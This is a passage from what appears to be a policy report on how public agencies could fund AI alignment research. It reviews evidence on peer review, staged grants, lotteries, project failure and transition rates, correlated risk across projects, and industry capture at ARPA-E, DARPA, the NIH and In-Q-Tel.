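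Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel one, after allowing for the applicant's publication record and other differences. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty, and among the more conventional ones a little extra novelty raised the score. The researchers think that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established way of thinking, but they did not measure how the research turned out, and they accept that very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

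Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, probably because specialists notice more problems. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. A funder's choice of reviewers can therefore decide who wins. When the researchers ranked the proposals by only the closest expert's score, the average proposal moved about 32 places out of 150.

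This second result complicates the case for expert managers. ARPA agencies hire managers for their expertise in a field, so these managers could judge proposals as harshly as specialist reviewers do. ARPA-E's managers seem to avoid this, perhaps because the agency encourages risk and they serve only a few years. Managers in a more cautious agency might use the same freedom to fund low-risk projects.

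### What a high score predicts

The largest body of evidence on review scores comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that research with better scores was more productive. According to the review article *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants in this study that scored one standard deviation worse typically led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer highly cited papers.

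*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) uses the same data but keeps only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

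Reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones, and they may recognise the top 2%, but they can't reliably rank the many good proposals, where most funding decisions fall. Citations are a crude measure of value, and both studies cover only funded research, so neither shows what the NIH missed by rejecting the rest. Even so, an ARPA-E manager who chooses a proposal scored 3.9 over one scored 4.2 is probably giving up very little information.

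### Evidence of favouritism

Defenders of peer review worry more about what replaces it than about lost information. A 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan illustrates the risk. Three anonymous experts, at least two of them from abroad, scored each of 4,488 applications. National councils of scientists and officials then chose 1,097 winners and did not have to give reasons. Some council members had applied for grants themselves, although they left the room when the council discussed their own applications.

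*Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' scores explained only a small part of who won funding in Kazakhstan. An applicant's closeness to the councils, through membership or a shared employer, mattered most. Men also won more often than women with similar academic records, although the two groups had received similar scores. Most agencies have stricter rules than Kazakhstan had. ARPA-E, for example, gives a proposal to a different manager if the first has a conflict of interest. But in Kazakhstan, as at ARPA-E, outsiders gave advice that insiders were free to reject.

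The NIH are a less extreme example, because their institute directors can fund a proposal ahead of others with better scores. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* estimates that about 119 applications led by white researchers won funding despite scores between the 35th and 59th percentiles. No application led by a Black researcher won funding with a score in that range. Black researchers submit about 1.5% of applications, so equal treatment might have produced just two or three such awards, and chance could explain some of the gap.

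Nobody has tested ARPA-E in the same way. Goldstein and Kearney had to remove applicants' identities from the data before taking it away, and they did not examine personal ties between managers and winners.

### Small first grants and open topics

An agency that can't predict which projects will succeed can spend less on failures by funding projects in stages. The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) gives a small firm a modest grant first and a larger one later if the work goes well. At the energy department, officials rank the applicants in each competition, using written reviews by outside experts. On average, a competition has 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. A separate office decides how many firms to fund, and the officials do not know this number when they rank the applicants.

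*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) compared firms just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it. These firms were alike before the award, so later differences between them should come from the grant. A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%, and its number of employees by 19%. A second grant of up to $1m doubled the weighted patent count but had no clear effect on the firm's growth. On these figures, a dollar spent on first grants produced about ten times as much patenting as a dollar spent on second grants. Each award a firm had already won reduced a grant's effect on patents by 20%.

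*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital. This is good evidence that small grants work but not that officials choose well, because the firms they ranked just below the funding cutoff would presumably have gained as much from the money. Investors do not seem to have relied on the officials' judgement either, since the paper concluded that the effect was probably not due to the award signalling quality. The most useful lesson for a funder of safety research is that giving ten teams £100,000 each can show which ideas deserve £1m, even if the funder is unsure about all of them at the start.

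The US Air Force's part of SBIR provides evidence on whether the agency or the firm should choose the topic. The Air Force traditionally asked small firms for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. The aim was to attract new companies and get technology to the Air Force faster, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022). Both kinds of competition used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal.

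*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) again compared narrow winners with narrow losers, among 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award. The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chances.

| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No gain |
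| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No gain |
| A patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain |
| Another SBIR award | No effect | More likely |

The conventional competitions seem to have produced firms that were good at winning them. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, but the comparison does not depend on anyone's opinion of the technology.

It is less clear whether open topics would do as much for safety research. Howell and colleagues think open topics worked because firms adapted products they were already developing for private customers, which the military had not known about. A team with no private customers has no such product to adapt. Howell and colleagues also found that, among conventional topics, those with looser wording led to more patenting. That finding may carry over better, so even an agency that knows what it wants should probably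 describe the problem and leave the solution open.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

If reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, an agency could ask them only to identify the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. *Research Funding* sets out the case for such a lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council was using one for its Explorer Grants by 2015.

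A lottery removes favouritism from the final choice and spares reviewers many hours arguing over small differences. Unlike averaging scores, it does not penalise a novel proposal that has passed the first stage. But the most unusual ideas may fail at that stage, since the same reviewers run it. A lottery also can't be used to build a set of projects that complement each other, as ARPA-E's managers try to do, and it makes no use of any ability reviewers have to spot the top 2%.

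Most of the evidence for lotteries is evidence that reviewers cannot reliably make fine distinctions between good proposals. Fang and colleagues cite New Zealand as a precedent, but they do not report whether its lottery funded better or worse research than a panel would have. Their argument does show that a lottery among good proposals would probably reduce quality only slightly, which makes it attractive to an agency that has another reason to use one.

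### Judging alignment proposals

All of these studies concern fields such as energy, medicine and military technology. Alignment research is harder to judge because it has fewer independent experts, deeper disagreement about what would help, and no market to expose mistakes.

#### Too few independent experts

AISI received more than 800 proposals for the Alignment Project. To get three reviews of each, it would have needed about 400 reviewers doing six reviews apiece, the median at ARPA-E. Many of the people best qualified to review alignment research were probably applying or working with an applicant. Three reviews of each of the 101 shortlisted proposals would take only about 50 people.

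This shortage is a reason to let a programme manager choose a shortlist and then have outsiders review it. The agency then needs a few excellent judges rather than hundreds of adequate ones. But a manager from a small field will know many of the applicants, and the Kazakh competition shows what can happen when insiders don't have to explain their decisions. The agency should therefore require managers to give written reasons whenever they overrule the reviewers, and publish those reasons.

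Reviewers from neighbouring fields could also help. A cryptographer can find a gap in a proof, and a statistician can tell whether an experiment is large enough, even if neither can judge how much the result would matter for safety. The agency would have to interpret their scores carefully, since Boudreau and colleagues found that people outside a field give its proposals higher scores than insiders do.

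#### Disagreement about what would help

A panel that averages its reviewers' scores would favour work that no school of thought objects to, which is not necessarily the work most likely to succeed. One expert may think that studying the inside of AI models is the best way to catch a model that deceives its users, while another expects the method to fail on larger models. Someone else may object that a new training technique is just product development. If two reviewers give a theoretical proposal 5 and two give it 1, its mean score of 3 puts it below a routine project that everyone rates 3.5.

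This is the best argument for looking for champions, as ARPA-E's managers do. A funder can also give champions a role in peer review. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that agencies try "golden tickets", which let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.

However, ARPA-E's reviewers mostly agreed on the goal, such as a lighter and cheaper car battery, and differed over whether a particular design would achieve it. Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as progress, so an enthusiastic review may show only that the reviewer and the applicant belong to the same school. A single manager might then fund one school and neglect the others. Appointing several managers with different views, each with a separate budget, would be safer. Leaving topics open would also help, because a detailed list of problems gives an advantage to applicants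 who share its author's views.

Low scores also need more attention than ARPA-E's managers give them. When a battery project fails, the agency mainly loses money, but a safety project could make AI models more capable or reveal something useful to an attacker, and perhaps only one reviewer will notice. An agency should separate such a warning from ordinary low scores and investigate it before the project can be funded through a manager's decision, a golden ticket or a lottery.

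#### No market to expose mistakes

An energy agency eventually learns whether anyone wants to buy the batteries it funded. Howell could measure the effect of grants because successful firms took out patents, hired people and attracted investors. An excellent alignment method that is given away might lead to no patents, hiring or investment, so a manager could fund poor projects for ten years without anyone being able to prove it.

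This problem is a reason to start with small grants and to choose some projects by lottery. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges new agencies to vary how they work so that they can find out what is effective. An agency with 90 sound proposals and money for 30 could let a manager choose ten, fund the ten remaining proposals with the highest scores, and draw the last ten by lot. Five years later, experts could judge the results without knowing how each project was chosen. Ten projects per method would reveal only a very large difference, so the agency would have to repeat this for several rounds. It should also follow the proposals it rejected, some of which would be funded elsewhere.

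Later judges of theoretical work would have finished research to assess, but they would still disagree about what counts as progress. Evaluation research is easier to judge, because a funder can measure how well a test works. Ordinary peer review with fairly specific topics may therefore be good enough for much of this work, particularly if a government body already knows what it needs to test. The case for champions, open topics and lotteries is stronger in alignment theory, because reviewers have much less evidence to judge it by.

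## How often funded work fails, and whether its results are used

Even a carefully chosen project can fail in four ways: the funder stops it early, it misses its technical target, the company doing it closes, or it produces a working result that nobody uses. DARPA's HACMS programme, for example, met its technical aims, but defence companies were slow to adopt its tools.

A single failure rate doesn't distinguish between projects that were stopped, missed their targets, or worked but were never used. Suppose an agency funds 100 projects. It stops ten, another 40 miss their targets, and 50 work, but only 15 of those find a user. The agency could truthfully report a failure rate of 10%, 50% or 85%, depending on which outcomes it counts as failures. Letting the ten hopeless projects continue would reduce its stop rate to zero without improving its research.

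Funders sometimes cancel projects for reasons unrelated to the research. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* describes how the US energy department kept a standard contract clause that made it easy for an administration to cancel projects, even though some staff strenuously objected. Counts of stopped projects also leave out awards dropped before a contract is signed, as ARIA's £18m award was.

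### ARPA-E: stopped projects and early results

The best figures come from ARPA-E, which has given researchers unusual access to its records. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that the agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. But the same chapter says that only 234 of the 471 projects started had been completed by the end of 2015, so the 440 probably include projects that were still running. If so, ARPA-E ended about 11% of its completed projects early.

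Managers rate each project every quarter. Green means it is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major milestones and may not recover. They gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. Missed milestones were the most common reason for stopping a project, and all but three of the stopped projects had red as their final rating.

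However, ARPA-E did not stop most of the projects that received a red rating. About 39% of all projects had at least one red rating, several times the share that ARPA-E stopped. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose time or funding was cut were less likely to produce early results, which may be due to the cut or to the weakness that led to it. Managers were more inclined to extend projects than to shorten them, and the average project gained six months and $200,000.

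About 70% of projects changed programme manager at least once, and the National Academies found no link between these changes and a project's early end or final rating. This is reassuring, since ARPA managers often leave before their projects finish. But a new manager has much less to go on when taking over half-finished work on alignment theory than when taking over a battery project, where they can measure how well the battery works.

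Projects that missed their technical targets are harder to count because the targets changed. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the agency's database did not separately record changes within a milestone. Revising a target often makes sense when early results show that it was too easy or impossible, but it also lets a manager record a failure as a success. A safety funder should keep the original target alongside the new one, with the reason for the change.

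#### What finished projects produced

Goldstein and Kearney also counted the early results of the 165 finished projects in their study of how ARPA-E chooses what to fund.

| Result | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% |
| At least one patent application | 42% |
| A market step, such as private investment or a new company | 32% |
| At least one of the three | 75% |
| All three | 8% |

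If publications, patents and market steps were unrelated, about 78% of projects would have at least one and 6% would have all three. The actual figures are close to that, so a project that did well on one measure was not much more likely to do well on another. The three therefore seem to measure different things, and adding them up does not give a general score for success. Some of the 25% of projects with no result had finished only recently, and papers can take a year or more to appear, so not all of these projects were failures.

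The US think tank ITIF (2018) reports that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely to produce both a patent and a publication as projects in the energy department's other research programmes. The comparison favours ARPA-E because the other programmes tend to specialise in either basic research, which leads to papers, or applied research, which leads to patents.

#### What happened to the start-ups

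*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compares 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-technology start-ups, including some that ARPA-E had rejected. After their awards, the funded companies patented at about twice the rate of the others. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, judged by survival, venture capital, and whether they were bought or listed on a stock market. But their business success did not differ significantly from that of clean-technology start-ups in general.

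The study covered only 25 funded companies, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) found that companies funded by the agency raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups and were especially likely to be among the top 10% of fundraisers. ITIF was arguing against cuts to ARPA-E at the time, and raising money is only one of the outcomes Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues examined.

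Company failures are hard to count, as the argument over the 2020 study shows. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020), ARPA-E complained that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that the team had included only companies that already existed when they won their awards, to compare like with like. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme manager, added that a sale is more often a sign of failure than success, because companies that give up usually sell their technology for much less than it cost to develop.

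Danielson would rather judge ARPA-E by its few biggest successes. In 2020 he named three companies that had come out of its projects and were together worth $8.5bn, about 2.5 times the agency's total spending until then. His investment firm had backed ten ARPA-E start-ups, so he had a stake in the argument. The companies' value is also not money returned to taxpayers.

### DARPA: transition rates and disputed successes

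DARPA has had some famous failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) mentions research on telepathy for spying, and a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which the agency's director called a "damn fool" project and stopped. These examples are little evidence of how often DARPA's work fails. Most studies of the agency are instead about transition, which means passing a result to someone who uses it.

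*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a study commissioned by DARPA, traced 18 programmes that began in 1991. Twelve (67%) led to a product that the armed forces adopted in equipment or in a major development programme. Data from private industry suggested that 18% to 25% would be normal for projects at a similar stage.

However, nine of the 18 programmes either aimed mainly to get a product into use or shared their costs with industry in a consortium. Of the other nine, five (56%) made the transition. The products of the 1991 programmes also had less impact than the average DARPA product of the 1990s, which suggests that DARPA took fewer risks with those programmes.

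Richardson also found that the number of successes counted depends on how thorough the search is. An earlier search for DARPA's successes in the 1990s had found only half of those from the 1991 programmes. Successes are hard to trace because managers leave after a few years, records are poor, and companies often forget to credit the agency. A low transition rate may therefore reflect bad record-keeping.

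Rates from other defence programmes vary just as widely.

| Projects | Share passed to a user | What affects the rate |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programmes begun in 1991 | 67% | Half aimed at early use or shared costs with industry |
| Technology Reinvestment Project, 1990s | 33% | Technology for both military and civilian markets |
| Rapid Innovation Program, projects completed by July 2014 | 50% | Only 44 projects had finished |
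| Defence Department transition programmes, reviewed in 2013 | Over 70% on average | Most choose fairly mature technology |

SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, compares the 33% rate of DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project with an estimated 18% for traditional defence research. GAO, Congress's auditor, calculated a 50% rate for the Rapid Innovation Program but thought it too soon to judge the programme. The highest rate, over 70%, comes from programmes' own reports to GAO. Most of those programmes did not track whether anyone kept using the technology, and an agency could reach the same rate by funding only easy projects.

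In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO tried to work out a transition rate for the 150 programmes that DARPA had completed successfully since 2010, but gave up because DARPA did not define or record transitions consistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives the example of a DARPA project that looked for ways to keep barnacles and algae off ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because it went on to further development, but GAO did not because its funding had then ended.

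GAO also concluded that DARPA gave transition lower priority than inventing radically new technology. It recommended regular reviews of each programme's transition plans, more training for managers and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department did not agree to take these steps, arguing that DARPA already discussed transition throughout a programme's life and gave managers training suited to their programmes. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

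### In-Q-Tel, Business Finland and FROs

Official reviews contain much less information about the other funders. Three of In-Q-Tel's 23 contracts had led to pilots when the 2001 panel examined it. Two years was too short to tell how many would fail, and no later public review gives a failure rate. In-Q-Tel's total of more than 800 companies does not show how many survived or how many of their products intelligence agencies still use.

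Business Finland reported about €62m in waived loans and ordinary bad debts for 2025, or 5% of what companies owed. The share lost over the seven or ten years of a loan could be much higher than this one-year figure. The figure also doesn't show how often research fails, because a company can repay a loan for a failed project from its other income, and grants, which nobody repays, aren't counted. The main evaluations of Tekes measured research spending, jobs, company survival and productivity. They did not report how many projects met their technical targets or how many results other people used.

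Too few FROs have reached the end of their planned five years for a failure rate to be meaningful. The Lean FRO has made widely used software, but one well-known success is not enough to predict how the others will turn out.

### Projects that fail together

AISI's Alignment Project began with 60 grants. If each project had a 5% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

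Suppose instead that all 60 projects depend on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, for instance that researchers can detect deception by studying the inside of an AI model. If the assumption is false, every project fails, so the chance of at least one success is half of 95%, or about 48%. Funding a thousand such projects would not raise that chance above 50%.

Part of this fall occurs because each project now has a 2.5% chance of success. But 60 independent projects with that chance would still give the funder a 78% chance of at least one success. The other 30 or so percentage points are lost because the projects all rely on the same assumption. The funder can recover much of this loss by dividing the projects equally among several unrelated assumptions, each as likely to be false as true.

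| Number of assumptions | Projects relying on each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48% |
| 2 | 30 | 63% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 6 | 10 | 74% |
| 60 | 1 | 78% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few alternatives, so a funder does not need to support every school of thought. The gain would be smaller in practice because real assumptions overlap. A funder could still ask every applicant what would have to be true for the project to work, then check how many of its grants depend on the same assumption.

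DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1bn on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, shows how a large programme can become dependent in this way. Its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, are the only two researchers Azoulay and colleagues knew of who had had access to DARPA's archives. Their book *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes a plan in which new chips, faster computers and AI software would support one another. The results would be used in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

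Much of the software relied on rules that engineers drew from interviews with human experts. These rules worked in narrow tasks but worked poorly in unexpected situations, and faster computers did not solve that problem. DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence that was the programme's main goal, but many of the projects it funded succeeded. They produced useful advances in parallel computing and computer vision, including early research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University.

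ARIA's first plan for Safeguarded AI carried a similar risk, because its languages, trained models and trials were all meant to support one kind of gatekeeper. The Alignment Project probably carries less of this risk, since its economists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers chose their own approaches.

### Who would use a safety result

A method that succeeds in the laboratory may still go unused. If 60 independent projects each had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 95%. If one in three successful methods found a user, the rate for the Technology Reinvestment Project, the chance of producing at least one that someone used would be 64%.

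GAO studied a random sample of ten DARPA programmes to see what helped their results reach users. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually visible at the start. Later, working with possible users and meeting clearly defined technical goals also helped. Ten programmes are too few to estimate each factor's effect reliably, but the findings suggest that a funder should look for users before the research begins.

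One ARPA-E programme funded 14 projects on new materials for the electronics that control electric power, and cancelled two within two years. The National Academies approved of the cancellations and thought the technology promising, but said the programme lacked "catchers", meaning companies ready to take over a technology that worked. Almost none of the big manufacturers had joined. Even a successful project would need two to five more years of funding to become a product, and few of the companies involved could afford that.

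AI companies are the obvious users of a new training or monitoring method, at least if it does not worsen or delay their products. But a company may doubt that a method tested on a small public model will work on its own models. Before funding starts, an agency could ask a company's engineers what result would persuade them to try the method, and on which model. The company would not have to promise to adopt it, but its answer would give the researchers a more useful target.

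Government testers such as AISI and CAISI have a more direct need for new evaluations. They could try an unfinished test on several companies' models and report its faults to the researchers. They need tests that are cheap enough to run often and hard for a model to recognise as tests. Their use of a test would be evidence of success, but it would make people safer only if a company or government acted on the results.

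Auditors will become another group of users when Illinois begins to require yearly audits in 2028. An auditor has to defend its conclusions, so it will want a test that gives the same answer when a different auditor runs it. It will probably also want a method that others already accept. Auditors are therefore unlikely to be the first to use a test, but once they adopt one they could use it every year.

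Standards bodies can turn a good method into a standard that many companies and auditors follow. They usually need several years to agree, and by then the original test questions may be easy for new models. A standard for how to design and run tests would last longer than a fixed set of questions. Someone also has to attend the meetings, answer objections and write drafts, and university researchers get little credit for this work. An agency could pay for it as part of the grant.

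Theoretical research will mostly be used by other researchers. A proof about supervising more capable AI systems may be useful if it helps someone design an experiment, even if no company reads it. Funders should not require every project to have a company's support, because that would push theorists towards problems that companies already want solved.

### Measures of success without sales

Without sales, a funder has to decide in advance what it would accept as proof that someone uses a result.

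| Type of work | Good evidence of success | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Testers run it on new models, and a finding changes a decision about release | Downloads or letters of support |
| Training or monitoring method | A developer uses it in a released model, and outsiders confirm that it works there | Good results on one small model |
| Theory | Independent experts check it, and others use it to solve another problem | Number of papers |
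| Negative result | Developers or researchers repair the faulty method or stop relying on it | The team's own claim that the method is useless |

When funders judge work by what is easy to count, people are tempted to produce more of whatever is counted. Norman Augustine, a retired defence executive who chaired the committee that called for ARPA-E's creation, told Physics Today that he discounts patents for this reason. Some organisations file four or five where one would do, to impress a boss or a funder, while some large companies avoid patents because they reveal what they are working on. A safety team could similarly split one finding into several papers, or count every copy of its software as a user.

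Better evidence of use is harder to get because an AI company may not want to admit that an outside test delayed its model, and it may have been about to make the same change anyway. The funder could ask for a confidential account of which model the company tested, what it found and what it did next, then publish totals without naming the companies.

Someone also has to trace a programme's results after its funding ends. An agency could set aside 1% of the programme's budget to do this after one year and again after five. On a £27m programme that would be £270,000, enough to interview the teams and their likely users. The agency should write down what counts as use before the projects start. Otherwise it may face a dispute like the one between DARPA and GAO over whether to count the project on barnacles.

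### When a negative result is worth paying for

The National Academies defended ARPA-E's tolerance of failure with a story about Thomas Edison. When a friend felt sorry that more than 9,000 experiments had not produced the battery he wanted, Edison replied that he now knew several thousand things that would not work. That knowledge is valuable to a private inventor mainly if a working battery follows, but a public funder can share it so that many other teams can avoid repeating the same failure.

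Suppose five AI companies each plan to spend £1m on a method for monitoring AI agents, and there is a 40% chance that it doesn't work. A £600,000 study could determine whether it works. If the method is faulty, the study would save the companies £5m, so the expected saving is £2m. Each company's share of that is £400,000, less than the cost of the study, so none of them would pay for it alone. A public funder could pay for the study and publish the result. The benefit may be larger than £2m, because a company that relies on a faulty monitor could also miss an agent doing serious harm.

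The study would be worth its cost even though it would probably find that the method works. A funder that judged researchers by how many methods they discredited would undervalue the study and encourage researchers to look for faults that don't matter.

A negative result is useful only if it shows that the idea itself failed. Many stopped projects leave this unclear, because the team may have missed its milestones by hiring too slowly or failing to get enough computing power. A misleading report could then discourage other researchers from pursuing a good idea. When an agency stops a safety project, it should therefore pay the team for a few more weeks to write up what it tried and release its code and data. If the result would lead others to abandon a promising method, the agency should also pay a second team to repeat the key experiment.

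## Do these funders serve the industry they fund?

The companies most likely to use a new AI safety method also build the systems that need it. A public funder wants their engineers' advice, needs access to their models and may hire their former staff. Critics of public agencies worry that this contact gradually leads a funder to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's, which economists call capture. A captured safety funder would still give grants but avoid funding research that might delay a product or embarrass its maker.

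### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, because trucks competed more with trains there. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry only half as much as one that served a single station.

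Stigler judged the purpose of a regulation by who gained from it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) consider this far too weak a test, since almost every public decision benefits somebody. An industry's gain from a decision can be a reason to suspect capture, but it is not enough to prove it.

Carpenter and Moss require three kinds of evidence for capture. A researcher must define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's deliberate actions were enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad decision is not capture. They accept that this standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

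Their book is about regulators, but the same tests can apply to funders. The hardest part is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the aims that the legislature has written into law. By that measure, an agency is not captured when it helps industry as the law directs.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose a £27m safety programme would produce £54m of public benefit without interference, but companies persuade it to spend a third of its money on work they would have done anyway. The benefit falls to £36m, so the programme is still worth its cost. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture and recommend reducing the influence. If companies diverted two-thirds of the money, the benefit would fall to £18m. This would be strong capture, and the public would do better to close the programme or replace it.

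Ordinary cooperation between a funder and a company can look like capture from outside. If a company's engineers tell a funder that a test takes too long to run, and the funder pays for a faster one, the company and the public both gain. It would be a sign of capture if the company persuaded the funder to drop the test because the test kept finding problems.

Companies can influence a funder in several ways.

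| Channel | How it could change a decision |
|---|---|
| Staff | A manager favours a former employer, or a company that might offer the next job |
| Agenda setting | Companies help to choose the topics, and awkward ones never reach the list |
| Shared funding | Officials avoid projects that might upset a donor |
| Board ties | A trustee recommends a company in which the trustee has a stake |
| Dependence | A company can withdraw the models, computing power or information that researchers need |

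### In-Q-Tel's trustees

The Wall Street Journal reported in *The CIA’s Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in the Shadows* (2016) that In-Q-Tel had invested at least 17 times in companies with a financial link to one of its trustees. Nearly half of the trustees had such a link, which probably means five, since Szoldra gives the number of trustees as 11 in *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups*. In three of the 17 cases, a trustee sat on the company's board.

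One of those three was Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, who joined the boards of both In-Q-Tel and the virtual-reality company Forterra in 2006. Forterra needed money, and its products had little commercial appeal. Boyd recommended it to In-Q-Tel, which invested the following year. He says he took no part in the decision and received nothing for the recommendation. Forterra later developed some tools that the military found useful and won government contracts, but it failed to attract commercial customers and closed in 2010. Boyd's stock options paid nothing, and he received $5,000 as the company shut down.

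In-Q-Tel allows trustees to recommend companies they have ties to, provided they disclose those ties to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stay out of the review and the vote. Its outside lawyer, Jeffrey Smith, told the Journal that In-Q-Tel needs trustees who know the industry and has to strike a balance. The CIA said the safeguards had worked well.

The Journal documented conflicts of interest but not capture. In-Q-Tel exists to find technology that intelligence agencies can use, and the Journal did not establish that it had picked worse technology because of its trustees. A fair test would compare companies tied to trustees with similar companies that had no ties, to see which were more likely to get money and which produced more working pilots. Outsiders cannot do this because In-Q-Tel keeps some investments secret.

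The case exposes a weakness in recusal, or staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Boyd did not vote, but he had already brought Forterra to In-Q-Tel's attention, and a trustee's recommendation probably has more influence than a stranger's letter. A trustee can also gain without receiving a fee. In-Q-Tel estimated at the time that each dollar it invested in a small company typically came with $15 from elsewhere, which makes the company more likely to survive and its stock options more valuable.

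Critics have also objected to the pay of In-Q-Tel's chief executive, which German put at $2m in 2025. Sue Gordon, the former CIA officer who drove In-Q-Tel's creation, replied that the head of a big defence company earns far more, and that reporters ignore what exists because of In-Q-Tel. High pay may be poor value for taxpayers, but it does not show that companies steer the organisation, and useful products do not rule out improper influence by its trustees.

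A government-backed investor in AI safety would also have difficulty finding trustees without conflicts of interest, because few people understand AI testing well enough to judge a start-up, and many of them will have advised, founded or invested in one. The investor could require a trustee to send any company they have ties to through the usual public application route, and hide the trustee's name from the staff who first review the application.

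### Staff who move between industry and government

DARPA deliberately hires programme managers who will leave within a few years, often for industry. In 2011 the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, complained that at least eight people from the defence company BAE Systems, or from AlphaTech, a firm BAE had bought, had worked in a DARPA office between 2002 and 2010. POGO also said that BAE had won a disproportionate share of contracts.

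The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013) rejected the complaint. The auditors examined the files of the seven people who were DARPA employees and found that these employees had followed the rules. The audit's table suggests that only one of the seven went from AlphaTech to DARPA and then to BAE, although the auditors relied on sources such as LinkedIn for people's later jobs and did not check the information.

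The auditors never calculated whether BAE had won more than its share of DARPA's awards, which they considered unnecessary because they had found no sign of bias. But an official can complete every form and still prefer a former employer's approach. The audit is therefore good evidence that DARPA applied its rules, but much weaker evidence that BAE's former staff had no effect on DARPA's decisions.

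In a sample of 40 senior DARPA employees, the auditors also found 39 notices in which staff recused themselves from matters involving particular companies, 30 because of financial interests and nine because they were looking for a job. In the BAE cases, managers four times allowed employees to work on matters involving the company despite possible doubts about their impartiality. Three of these permissions waived the usual one-year ban on dealing with a former employer. A safety agency would face the same pressure to make exceptions, because the person with a conflict may be the only one who understands the proposal.

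ARPA-E's rule is to pass a proposal to another manager when the first has a conflict of interest. This works well if an agency employs several experts in the same subject. An agency with one specialist in alignment theory would have to bring in someone from outside, who might know the same applicants.

#### Regina Dugan and RedXDefense

A more serious case involved Regina Dugan, a DARPA director who had run RedXDefense, a company that made equipment for detecting explosives. DARPA gave the company a $1.3m contract in 2005, four years before she became director. As director, she formally disqualified herself from decisions about the company, which still owed her $250,000 in 2010, according to press reports.

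The Department of Defense's *Report of Investigation* drew on interviews with Dugan and 33 other witnesses. Investigators found that she had used parts of a presentation she developed at RedXDefense to brief senior defence officials on how to defeat homemade bombs. The briefings included the company's slogan and the results of trials that used its products. They concluded that she had broken the ban on using her office to endorse a product or company, and had created possible business for RedXDefense. They found no evidence that she had asked officials to consider the company or that the briefings had brought it new revenue. They did not uphold the other allegations against her.

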